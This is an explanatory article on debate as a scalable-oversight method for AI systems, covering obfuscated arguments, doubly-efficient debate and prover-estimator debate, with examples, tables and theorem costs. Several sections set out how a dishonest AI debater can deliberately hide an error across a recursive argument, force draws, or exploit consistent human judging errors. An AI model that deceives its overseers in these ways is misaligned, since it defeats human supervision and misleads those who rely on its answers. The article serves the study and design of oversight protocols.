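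Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest side can present the quick test together with a proof that the test works. The dishonest side can reply that the proof contains an error it cannot locate, which is also what the honest side says about the ranges. But the proof is fairly short, and the honest side could probably convince the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The dishonest side's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one. The problem remains for subjects where nobody can make that comparison for the judge.

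### How to hide an error on purpose

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building such an argument. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but only about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed true. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and uses the same recipe to defend both points.

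A version in formal logic shows what this does to the error. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a fact that neither debater can settle. The dishonest side makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If *A* is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. If *A* is true, claim 2 is false, because *F* is false. The critic knows all this but can only give each claim a 50% chance of being false.

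Next, the dishonest side supports claim 1 with another unsettled fact, *B*. It first says that if *B* is true, then claim 1 is true. It then says that if that statement is true, claim 1 is true. It supports claim 2 in the same way with a third fact, *C*. The argument now has four steps, and again exactly one is false.

| *A* | *B* | *C* | The false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | If *B*, then claim 1 |
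| False | False | Either | If that statement holds, then claim 1 |
| True | Either | True | If *C*, then claim 2 |
| True | Either | False | If that statement holds, then claim 2 |

If the three facts are independent and each is 50% likely, each step has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further level doubles the number of steps, but still only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps, each 99.9% likely to be true.

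A critic who can only guess which branch to follow reaches the false step on average once in 1,024 debates, and needs 3,067 debates for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Checking all 1,024 steps would take less work, so recursion doesn't save the critic from searching the whole argument, as it was supposed to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, in general, a guessing critic needs about *q*ᵈ debates to catch one error, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round and *d* is the number of rounds.

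### Two situations that look alike to the judge

The table compares this situation with its mirror image, in which a dishonest critic attacks a sound argument of the same length.

| | False conclusion, honest critic | True conclusion, dishonest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent's position | An error is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| Critic's position | There is an error, but I can't find it | The same |
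| False steps | 1 of 1,024 | None |
| Chance that a randomly chosen step passes a check | 99.9% | 100% |

Only the last two rows differ, and the judge can't observe either without a great deal of checking. If a judge starts out undecided and finds that ten randomly chosen steps are correct, its confidence in the argument should rise from 50% to 50.2%. After a hundred correct steps, its confidence should be about 53%. To reach 90%, it has to check 911 of the 1,024 steps.

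Requiring the critic to name the faulty step protects the false argument as well as the true one. The honest critic has to guess, and 1,023 times out of 1,024 it names a correct step, which the dishonest proponent then defends. The rule from Irving and colleagues that exposing one flaw is enough to win doesn't help here, because the critic can't find the flaw.

If the judge accepts "there is an error somewhere" as a sufficient objection, both arguments lose, and no compromise between the two rules helps. Completeness and soundness together require the judge to accept the true argument more than half the time and the false one less than half the time. But a judge who checks ten steps sees the same thing in both arguments about 99% of the time, so its acceptance rates for them can differ by at most one percentage point.

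In formats where both sides present arguments, the dishonest debater may aim for a draw instead of a win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that if a debater loses by failing to find a flaw in its opponent's argument, the dishonest side can force a draw with an obfuscated argument, because neither side then finds a flaw in the other's argument. In the interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because debates that always end in draws are useless for training.

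### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano wrote dishonest arguments for three of the physics problems their debaters had been using, which involved icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which the answers to several subquestions are supposed to imply the answer to the question above them. In one tree, answering yes to two subquestions is meant to show that something speeds up. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

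One reader of their post noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally. Someone who knew nothing about the problem except that the answer was wrong would have given the same probabilities.

For comparison, they also drew parts of honest arguments as trees. One already had around thirty nodes with less than half of it expanded. At its endpoints, where the judge would have to decide, the largest disagreement was the one mentioned earlier, roughly 100% against 96%. A critic who spreads its doubt evenly will produce numbers like these. If it claims only that one of thirty statements is false, it will give each about a 97% chance of being true.

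Such small disagreements add up. Thirty independent statements that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true. Judges often needed 99% confidence to settle a single statement, which is hard to reach on a subject they did not know well. The team picked judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. In a longer argument, the gap at each endpoint will be even smaller, so the judge will need even more confidence.

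Another honest argument, about three icebergs, would probably have lost if the debate had ended at one particular true statement. To make that part convincing, the debater would have had to rebuild it around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. That would have made the honest argument longer, and so harder to tell apart from an obfuscated one.

All this evidence is qualitative and comes from a small group of researchers and contractors who knew the subject. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often obfuscated arguments won. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had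 tested this systematically. The team also saw the tactic in free-form debates, but its benefit was less clear there because dishonest debaters had so many other ways to cause confusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these results. They note that obfuscation emerged naturally in the human debates and suggest that training is likely to lead to it in some settings. But the people in these debates were deliberately looking for ways to break the rules, so the debates are weak evidence about what a model would learn. Still, people may be worse at this strategy than models would be, as was acknowledged in the reply to the same reader's question.

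### Whether the judge could learn to recognize them

Barnes and Christiano argue that honest arguments often rely on a long chain of claims in which every link has to hold, as the physics trees show. A judge who refused to trust arguments of this kind would therefore reject honest ones too. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years, so even experts don't reliably notice when something is wrong.

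Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument, that it doesn't reflect how the debater reached its answer, is unreliable because an honest debater often can't present its real reasoning either. An expert uses shortcuts based on experience, and to persuade a layperson it has to justify each shortcut or construct a longer argument without them.

Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The quantum case is more relevant because debate is meant to supervise AI systems on subjects the judges don't understand. The honest debater's suspicion of an argument also doesn't help much unless the debater can explain it to the judge.

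### Debating whether the critic could have found the flaw

The reader who asked about other experts also proposed that the honest debater could respond by starting a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes and Christiano's analysis allows for this, because the two situations stay indistinguishable only if an honest proponent can't convince the judge that its critic would have found an error if there were one. In the factoring example, the proponent probably can convince the judge, because the proof of the quick test is short.

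The reply was that this proposal is the obvious next step, but that the reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will be clean and another messy, without being able to say why. A language model's knowledge may often be like this, learned from many examples rather than derived step by step. The model could claim that an approach worked on the first half of its training examples and that it worked on the second, and invite its opponent to dispute either claim. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the approach did on each half, so the opponent again has to choose between two claims without knowing which is false.

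*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the complexity theory of debate, suggests testing the proponent instead. In the factoring example, the critic chooses two large primes and multiplies them. It shows the product to a copy of the proponent that has not seen the debate and asks whether the number has a factor in particular ranges. Because the critic chose the primes, it can prove the copy wrong if the copy says that a range contains no factor when it does. This would expose a proponent that claims to know things it cannot work out.

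This test works only if the critic can create problems that it can solve and that the proponent can't tell apart from the real ones. The critic can't always do this. In one counterexample, the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input, turns into a fixed output. The critic can't easily create a solved case, because finding even one such input is hard. If the output may vary, the critic can create solved cases by choosing an input first and computing the output from it.

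A commenter raised the more basic objection that the copy could just answer "I don't know." The proponent could then keep claiming to know the answers in the real debate, perhaps truthfully if it had made that number itself. The reply conceded that such an answer would count against the proponent only if the test problems and the real ones were known to be similarly difficult, and that nobody had found a useful way to define similar difficulty.

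### Arguments that are hard to obfuscate

Another commenter on the 2024 post doubted that dishonest debaters can generally hide errors so easily. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy with prime numbers but may not be in many other subjects. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations may soon contradict itself if it lies about what a sentence means.

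The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. For instance, a debater asked for the best available option can offer the best it has found while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. But in most such cases, an opponent with somewhat more computing power could find the better option and win. Factoring is unusual because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide. Whether natural subjects contain many such gaps is an empirical question, and the physics arguments are too few to answer it.

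Robust arguments, which rest on many independent supports, also avoid the problem, because the critic doesn't need to know where the errors are. If a conclusion can only be false when at least a quarter of its 1,024 supporting claims are false, ten random checks will find a false one 94% of the time. Li and colleagues' example of a claim backed by two thirds of the published papers is of this type. The supports have to be independent, though, because twenty studies that used the same faulty instrument are only one piece of evidence. Many arguments can't take this form. A mathematical derivation, for example, usually fails if one step does.

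### Which arguments a judge can trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only when choosing branches at random would be enough to find a flaw. This is the case when the argument is small enough for a search to find a single error, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many errors. Debate could then still check arguments too long for a person to follow unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. If an argument is that small, the debaters could also write it out in full, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every step.

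They had hoped to reward the correct answer whenever a model can find it efficiently, even if the full justification is far too long to write down. They now believe that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't produce, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step.

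Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors. The other is to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its training data without justifying it again in each debate. They expected to learn more about this from theory and machine-learning experiments than from further debates between people. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described changes to debate that would avoid the problem as active research.

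## Writing out the whole argument before it is challenged

The dishonest side in the factoring example benefits from never having to write out its full argument. It can claim in one line that a huge range contains no factor of RSA-2048, but ruling out the possible factors one by one would take about 10³⁰⁸ lines. *Doubly-efficient debate* (first posted by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024) requires the proponent to write down every step before the critic objects.

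### The protocol

1. The proponent writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a human to check.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step relies on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and decides whether the disputed step is correct. If it is, the proponent wins. If not, the critic wins.

Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others depend on human judgment, such as whether a sentence in a contract is ambiguous. For these, the proponent writes down what it predicts a human would say. A real person answers only if the critic disputes the prediction, so each debate needs at most one human judgment.

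The honest side can use this format to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime. It writes out the short proof that the quick test works, then the test itself. The test takes about 2,000 squarings of 617-digit numbers, which come to nearly 800 million single-digit multiplications. Nobody could read all of this, but a computer can easily write it. The other debater can rerun it to look for errors, and the judge might only have to check a single step, such as whether 7 × 8 is 56.

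Writing out the whole argument first also stops the proponent from changing its steps to suit the critic's objections. Suppose step 40 of an argument about a program concludes that a function returns 7, but step 900 assumes it returns 8. If the proponent explained only the steps the critic asked about, it could answer 7 for step 40 and 8 for step 900. When both steps are already written, the critic can point to step 900 and the judge can check it against step 40. In cross-examination, questioning saved copies of a debater has a similar effect, because it commits the debater to answers it has not written down.

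### What the theorem guarantees

Let *T* be the number of steps needed to solve the problem when nobody has to be convinced, and *ℓ* the length of a question put to a human. O(*x*) means at most some constant multiple of *x*. For any problem that an algorithm can solve in *T* steps with access to human judgments, the honest side always wins, at the following cost:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest proponent's work | O(*T* log *T*) |
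| Honest critic's work | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Judge's work | O(*ℓ* log *T*) |
| Human judgments | O(1) |

The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. In the 2018 result, the number of human judgments could grow with the length of the computation.

The proof has two cases. If the claim is true, the honest proponent writes a correct argument, and every step the critic could name passes the check. If the claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, and the honest critic finds it by working through the steps itself, which takes about as long as solving the problem. The factor log *T* comes from keeping track of positions in the argument. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the judge's work, and the debate still needs at most one human judgment.

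The guarantee also covers problems where the proponent first has to propose a solution, such as a plan for a research project. The proponent writes out the plan and then the argument that it is sound. The theorem doesn't count the work of finding the plan, which may be the hardest part.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. The assumption of equal ability matters little here, since the honest debater only has to be able to carry out the steps. The assumption of truthfulness does matter, because a false argument wins if the critic fails to point out its error. Chen and colleagues show that a judge can rely on spot checks instead of a critic when a computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The critic is therefore most useful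 for fragile arguments, where the result depends on every answer being right and a judge without a critic would have to check them all to find a single error.

### Why flooding and vague doubt gain nothing

As in the logic-gate debate described earlier, the critic has to name one step and loses if that step is correct. It therefore gains nothing by raising twenty baseless objections instead of one, or by claiming that something is probably wrong somewhere. Banning vague doubt doesn't hurt an honest critic, who can always find the error because it can check each step and the argument is short enough to check in full.

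Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate after training, without human judges, and to trust the proponent's output unless the critic points out a flaw. But during training, a critic facing a correct argument loses whether it objects or stays silent, so it has no reason to learn to stay silent. Once nobody checks its objections, it could block correct outputs. A small penalty for failed objections would probably solve this. The penalty would be safer here than in the propose-critique-decide format, because judging a single step is easier than judging a whole critique.

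### When human judgment is uncertain

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed or a sentence is ambiguous. For such questions, the debaters state probabilities, as in the earlier caffeine example. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the theorem needs a further condition. A computation is *K-Lipschitz* if shifting the probabilities of the human answers by at most *δ* always shifts the probability of the final result by less than *Kδ*. A smaller *K* means the result is less sensitive to errors in the probabilities.

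Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question. If each person's chance of saying yes shifts by one percentage point, the expected share of yes answers also shifts by one point, so *K* is about 1. Now suppose the result is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. A single wrong answer reverses it. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the result is right only 57% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Here *K* is about 100.

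Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of debates under this condition, and repetition can raise that figure. The honest side's work is O(*K*²*T* log *T*), the judge's work is O(*K*² + *ℓ* log *T*), and the number of human judgments is O(*K*²). If *K* is fixed, the number of human judgments still doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But if *K* grows as fast as √*T*, the debate saves nothing, because the judge could carry out the computation directly with at most *T* human answers. In the odd-or-even example, *K*² is 10,000, so asking all 100 people would take far less work.

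The constants are also very large. The 20 million human answers mentioned earlier are for *K* = 1, and the same formula gives about 2 billion for *K* = 10. The condition still seems reasonable, since a result that tiny errors in human judgment can overturn is not worth much even if computed perfectly.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof of this result in Lean, with slightly different constants, which the paper recommends trusting over its own. The Lean version covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of questions to humans, but not the other running times. It also takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't check how the two debaters generate them together.

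### The price of writing everything down

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this burden in their 2025 paper by returning to the AI that submits a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, the dispute came down to which version of a library the production system runs, which came up only because the reviewer asked. If the first AI has to write everything out beforehand, it must document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. This includes the library version and every other fact about the production system that a reviewer might question.

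If each claim rests on *q* subclaims and the argument is *d* levels deep, the full argument ends in *q*ᵈ separate points. A recursive debate follows one branch, so the proponent writes only *q* subclaims in each of *d* rounds.

| Subclaims per claim (*q*) | Levels (*d*) | Endpoints of the full argument (*q*ᵈ) | Subclaims on one branch (*q* × *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 million | 60 |
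| 10 | 12 | 1 trillion | 120 |

An AI could write out a million points, though perhaps not for every question in a training run. A trillion would be too many to write for almost any purpose. Keeping the number of human judgments constant helps little when the debaters can't write out the argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, argues that a human-checkable version of an AI's reasoning should exist if one accepts the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so translating the AI's reasoning into steps a human can check should take only polynomially more steps. But that can still be far too many, since squaring a million steps gives a trillion. Brown-Cohen and Irving worry most about a model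 that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Justifying one of its quick answers to a human might take about as many steps as there are items in that data.

The natural remedy is to write the argument in steps that the debaters understand, and expand only the disputed one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 of these steps, and each takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to explain. Writing everything out takes a million steps, while writing the short version and expanding one step takes 2,000. But this makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because a critic who can't tell which of the 1,000 short steps is false has to expand them all. The protocols in the next two sections try to restore recursion without this problem.

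Each step must also make sense on its own. The work needed to judge a step depends on *ℓ*, the length of the question a person has to read. Brown-Cohen and Irving mention Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws and hid in them a few phrases that gave him enormous power, without the legislators who passed them noticing. A critic could point to such a phrase, but it may look harmless until someone reads it together with a definition forty pages away. Whoever writes the argument would therefore have to explain what each phrase allows in combination with the rest of the law. If the judge had to read the whole law to rule on one phrase, *ℓ* would be the length of the law and the judge would save no time.

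### Writing first and quoting later

A reader commenting on Barnes and Christiano's post about obfuscated arguments suggested a similar rule. Each debater would first write a detailed argument that the judge can understand, and then read the other's. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the other's text. If the honest side quoted a passage and called it unsupported, the dishonest side would have to reply with the sentences that support it. The reader expected that the honest side could always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement.

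Barnes replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down, which limits it to the complexity class MA. Barnes still thought it was a good suggestion and called it "close to how I imagine we'd actually run debate in practice."

The reader's rule doesn't limit the number of quotations, so a dishonest critic could call one passage after another unsupported. Answering takes much less work than in an ordinary debate, because the honest side has already written the supporting sentences and only has to quote them. But the judge still has to read each exchange, which is a reason to prefer the 2023 protocol's limit of one objection.

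The automatic checker that Barnes and Christiano suggested for written-out arguments would need no debate. But if it wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms on a correct argument of a million steps. In the debate, the critic has to pick one of these, and a person rules on it.

### More steps give the critic more to choose from

The human judge may make mistakes, but random ones do little harm because the judge rules on only one step. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct step 1% of the time at random, a dishonest critic wins 1% of debates, however long the argument is.

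Mistakes people make consistently are more dangerous, because the critic can look for them. Suppose people reliably reject one correct step in 10,000, perhaps because it involves a counterintuitive fact about probability. A correct argument of a million steps then contains about 100 steps that people would wrongly reject. The critic can no longer win by raising many objections, but it can search the whole argument for one of these steps and win by challenging it. A dishonest proponent can exploit the same weakness by choosing a false step that people reliably accept.

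Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such biases among the problems left for future work. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also names consistent human error as a weak point of debate. Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. An honest proponent that expects the mistake can break the affected step into smaller, more convincing ones, but it has to do this before the critic objects, because it can't add to the argument afterward.

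## Prover-estimator debate: doubts stated as probabilities

Writing out the whole argument stops a dishonest proponent from hiding an error in unwritten steps, but many arguments are too long to write out. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, returns to recursion and gives the critic an easier task. The critic, called the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to name a faulty step. The proponent, called the *prover*, has to find an estimate that is wrong. If neither side can locate the error, the prover now fails instead of the critic.

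A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version by changing the definition of a stable argument. The new definition uses the marginal probability of each subclaim (its overall chance of being true), while the old one used conditional probabilities (its chance of being true given the subclaims before it). Older accounts, including the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), follow the first version. The rules and theorems below come from the revision.

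### The rules

The debate has *d* levels, and at each level the prover divides a claim into *q* subclaims. The designers also choose a number ρ (rho), which sets how delicate an argument may be.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces a "true" or "false". If this matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small initial reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1).
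2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims. This assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, such as "all true" or "only the third is false".
4. A random draw picks one combination from this distribution, and a fixed rule determines whether the current claim would be true in that case. The result counts as 1 or 0. If the prover said "too low", it earns the result minus the estimator's earlier figure. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
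5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The estimator's marginal probability for that subclaim becomes the figure under dispute, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After *d* levels, a human judges the remaining subclaim. The human's verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^*d* in the first to 1 in the last.

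Step 4 catches an estimator that contradicts itself. Suppose it calls a claim 5% likely, then gives a distribution over the subclaims that implies the claim is 60% likely. A prover that said "too low" earns, on average, 0.55 times that round's stake. The estimator can avoid this loss by keeping its estimates consistent, but it then has to carry any false estimate through the subclaims to the human judge.

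Flooding has little effect under these rules, because recursion again narrows the dispute to one subclaim. Stating a doubt also now carries a risk, because the prover can bet against it.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the earlier protocols, the critic would have to guess and would be wrong nine times out of ten.

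Here, the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. For the subclaims, it assumes that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a marginal probability of 90%. These estimates are consistent because one false subclaim makes the main claim false. The prover therefore earns nothing from step 4 and has to pick a subclaim and bet on the judge's verdict.

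| Prover's bet on a random subclaim | If it is true (9 in 10) | If it is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% is too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 90% is too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

The prover gains nothing on average from either bet. It also does not get the initial reward, because it called the main claim true and the estimator called it false. The estimator has kept a false argument from succeeding without finding the error, using only a vague belief that something is wrong somewhere.

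If the prover divides the chosen subclaim into ten again and the error is equally well hidden, the estimator gives each new subclaim a probability of 99%, and it can do the same at every level. The same method works for the factoring example, where the estimator can be sure that a factor exists without knowing which range contains it.

Now suppose that the argument is sound and a dishonest estimator gives the same figures. All ten subclaims are true, so the prover can pick any of them, bet that 90% is too low, and earn 0.1 every time. The judge still can't tell the two cases apart after one debate, because in nine out of ten debates about the false argument it also sees a true subclaim and a prover that wins 0.1. The difference appears only in the average over many debates. The protocol is therefore suitable for training, which works with averages, but much less suitable for deciding whether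 to believe a single answer.

The example assumes that the prover knows no more than the estimator about where the error is. If the prover knows that the error is among the first five subclaims, it can pick one of the last five, bet that 90% is too low, and always win 0.1. An estimator that also knew this would give the last five subclaims 100% and the first five 80%, and the prover's average gain would return to zero. The estimator therefore needs to know as much as the prover, even if neither knows which subclaim is wrong.

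### What makes an argument stable

An honest prover can earn a reliable profit only if small errors in the estimates for the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *ρ-stability*. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and consider any joint distribution that gives each subclaim at most a probability ε of differing from its correct answer. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then comes out wrong with probability at most

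ρ × ε,

for every value of ε. This has to hold for each claim that the debate might reach.

A low ρ means that an argument is robust. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10 when it is sound, because an estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and still make the main claim certain to fail, by saying that exactly one subclaim is false. If the main claim needed only eight of the ten subclaims to be true, at least three would have to be false for it to fail, and ρ would drop to about 3.3. If it needed only one, all ten would have to be false, and ρ would be 1.

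The same example shows why the choice between marginal and conditional probabilities matters. The dishonest estimator's marginal probabilities for the sound argument's subclaims are each off by ten percentage points. Its conditional probabilities get steadily worse. It gives the first subclaim 90%, but its distribution implies that if the first nine are true, the tenth must be false, which is off by a hundred points. The prover can penalize only the ten-point error, because only the marginal probability carries over to the next round. A condition that limits the damage from small conditional errors still would not cover this estimator, because its conditional errors become large.

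With stability, lying costs the estimator more than it gains. Take one level and ρ = 4, and suppose that the main claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of zero. This saves the estimator 1/16, the initial reward it would otherwise have paid. Let *s* be the largest error in its marginal figures for the subclaims. Because the argument is stable, the random draw makes the main claim false with probability at most 4*s*. The prover bet that zero was too low, so it earns at least

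(1/4) × (1 − 4*s*) = 1/4 − *s*

in the consistency check. It then pursues the subclaim with the largest error and earns *s* from the judge. The total is at least 1/4, whatever *s* is, compared with the 1/16 that an honest estimator would have paid. If the estimator admits the truth early, it pays in the consistency check, and if it admits it late, it pays in the last round.

### The two guarantees

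The completeness theorem covers an honest prover that knows the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend and has a ρ-stable argument. Such a prover expects to earn at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. If each of the two conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of the questions, this guarantee holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

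The soundness theorem does not require stability. For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most

(share of correct answers)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η (eta) is a margin that can be made as small as desired. A prover that always lies earns at most η on average. The estimator needs a number of operations of order

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question in bits and each operation may consult the prover. Such an estimator exists even if the prover's argument is unstable and nobody can answer its subclaims.

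The proof of soundness resembles how a weather forecaster might improve. Suppose a gambler notices that it rains on more than 30% of the windy days with a 30% forecast. The forecaster can raise the forecast for windy days, and the gambler then has to look for another pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of subclaims. Whenever a test based on the prover's behavior can distinguish its estimates from the true answers, they adjust the estimates so that the test no longer works. They show that this process ends after at most about 9 × 2^*q*/δ² adjustments, where δ is the advantage a test may keep. The final estimator may still give little information about any particular subclaim, but the prover can no longer profit by betting against it.

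Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a good estimator of bounded size exists, but training has to find one by other means.

The estimator's errors also need only cancel out on average over the questions, and the right estimator depends on which prover it faces. The result is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Li and colleagues consider this a serious practical drawback. They expect training to be more stable under a protocol like theirs, which gives each debater one honest strategy that is best against every opponent.

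### What the numbers mean for training

The guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper or more delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal.

| ρ | Levels (*d*) | Guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(*d*+1) | Debates per useful signal, about ρ^*d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 | 1,024 |
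| 10 | 5 | 1/1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If each claim has ten subclaims, a critic that follows branches at random needs about 100,000 debates to find one error at a depth of five. A stable argument with ρ = 4 reduces this number by a factor of about a hundred, but with ρ = 10 there is no reduction.

The estimator's cost is a bigger obstacle. The part of it that depends on the number of subclaims is *q* × 2^(3*q*):

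| Subclaims per claim (*q*) | *q* × 2^(3*q*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 4 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 11 billion |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The estimator's work grows so steeply because it has to assign a probability to each of the 2^*q* combinations. The theorem therefore treats *q* as a small constant. Keeping *q* small conflicts with stability, since the easiest way to make an argument robust is to give each claim many supports.

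Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that at equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if η equals ε/ρ^(*d*+1). (This ε is a target error rate, unrelated to the one in the definition of stability.) Suppose each claim has four subclaims, ρ is 2, there are three levels, and the developer wants more than 95% of answers to be correct. Then ε is 0.01 and η is 1/1,600. The formula gives about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each bit of the question, before multiplying by an unstated constant. The full argument has only 64 endpoints, so writing it out would take far fewer operations.

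Greater depth does not necessarily help. With each extra level, the bound grows by a factor of slightly more than ρ², while the number of endpoints grows by a factor of *q*. The bound can fall below the work needed to write out the argument only if *q* is larger than ρ², and even then only for very deep arguments. But the bound is an upper limit taken from a proof, and a language model that has already learned which kinds of claims tend to be true might need far less, though this would have to be tested by experiment.

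The equilibrium theorem also requires the prover to have a stable argument, and to know the answers to its subclaims, on all but a fraction η of questions. In the example, each condition may fail on only one question in 1,600. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it may fail on only one in about 410,000. The limit is this strict because a question where a condition fails can lower the prover's payoff by up to about 1, while a question where both hold may raise it by only 1/4,096.

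Developers could use the prover's average earnings to check whether training has worked. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an average close to 1/256 means that most answers are correct, because a prover that lied often could not earn that much. This holds only if the estimator is playing about as well as it can. A weak estimator also loses to dishonest provers, so high earnings would not be evidence of correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. They also suggest taking the estimates from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers, or from repeated samples, instead of using the full joint distribution.

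### Correct arguments that lose

Under these rules, a dishonest prover gains nothing from hiding an error. However, a dishonest estimator can still defeat a correct argument that is too fragile by giving the same probabilities that an honest estimator gives against a false argument.

The sound argument again has ten subclaims that must all be true, but now each subclaim rests on ten more in the same way. The designers have set ρ to 4, but the argument has a ρ of 10. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero, its subclaims 90%, and the ones below those 99%. These figures are consistent with one another, so the prover earns nothing until the last round, when it wins 0.01.

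| Levels | Prover earns if the estimator is honest | Prover earns if the estimator spreads doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.001 |

The dishonest estimator would do better to tell the truth when there is one level, but from two levels on it loses less by lying, because its error shrinks tenfold at each level while the stakes grow only fourfold. Against this estimator, the prover would even earn more by calling the true claim false, since it would then collect the initial reward.

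Setting ρ to 10 makes honesty the better choice again, but it lowers the honest prover's guaranteed reward at three levels from 1/256 to 1/10,000. Designers have to choose between rejecting fragile arguments and training on a barely detectable signal.

In software, the prover can often strengthen its case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the AI that submits a large change to a program. An estimator who reads the code may suspect a bug without finding one. If the prover supplies enough tests, the estimator can doubt each test separately and still have to concede that the program probably works. Brown-Cohen and Irving contrast this with a submission that puts all the logic into one giant function. Such a function is probably full of bugs that neither its author nor its reviewer could locate, and the estimator can safely give it low probabilities.

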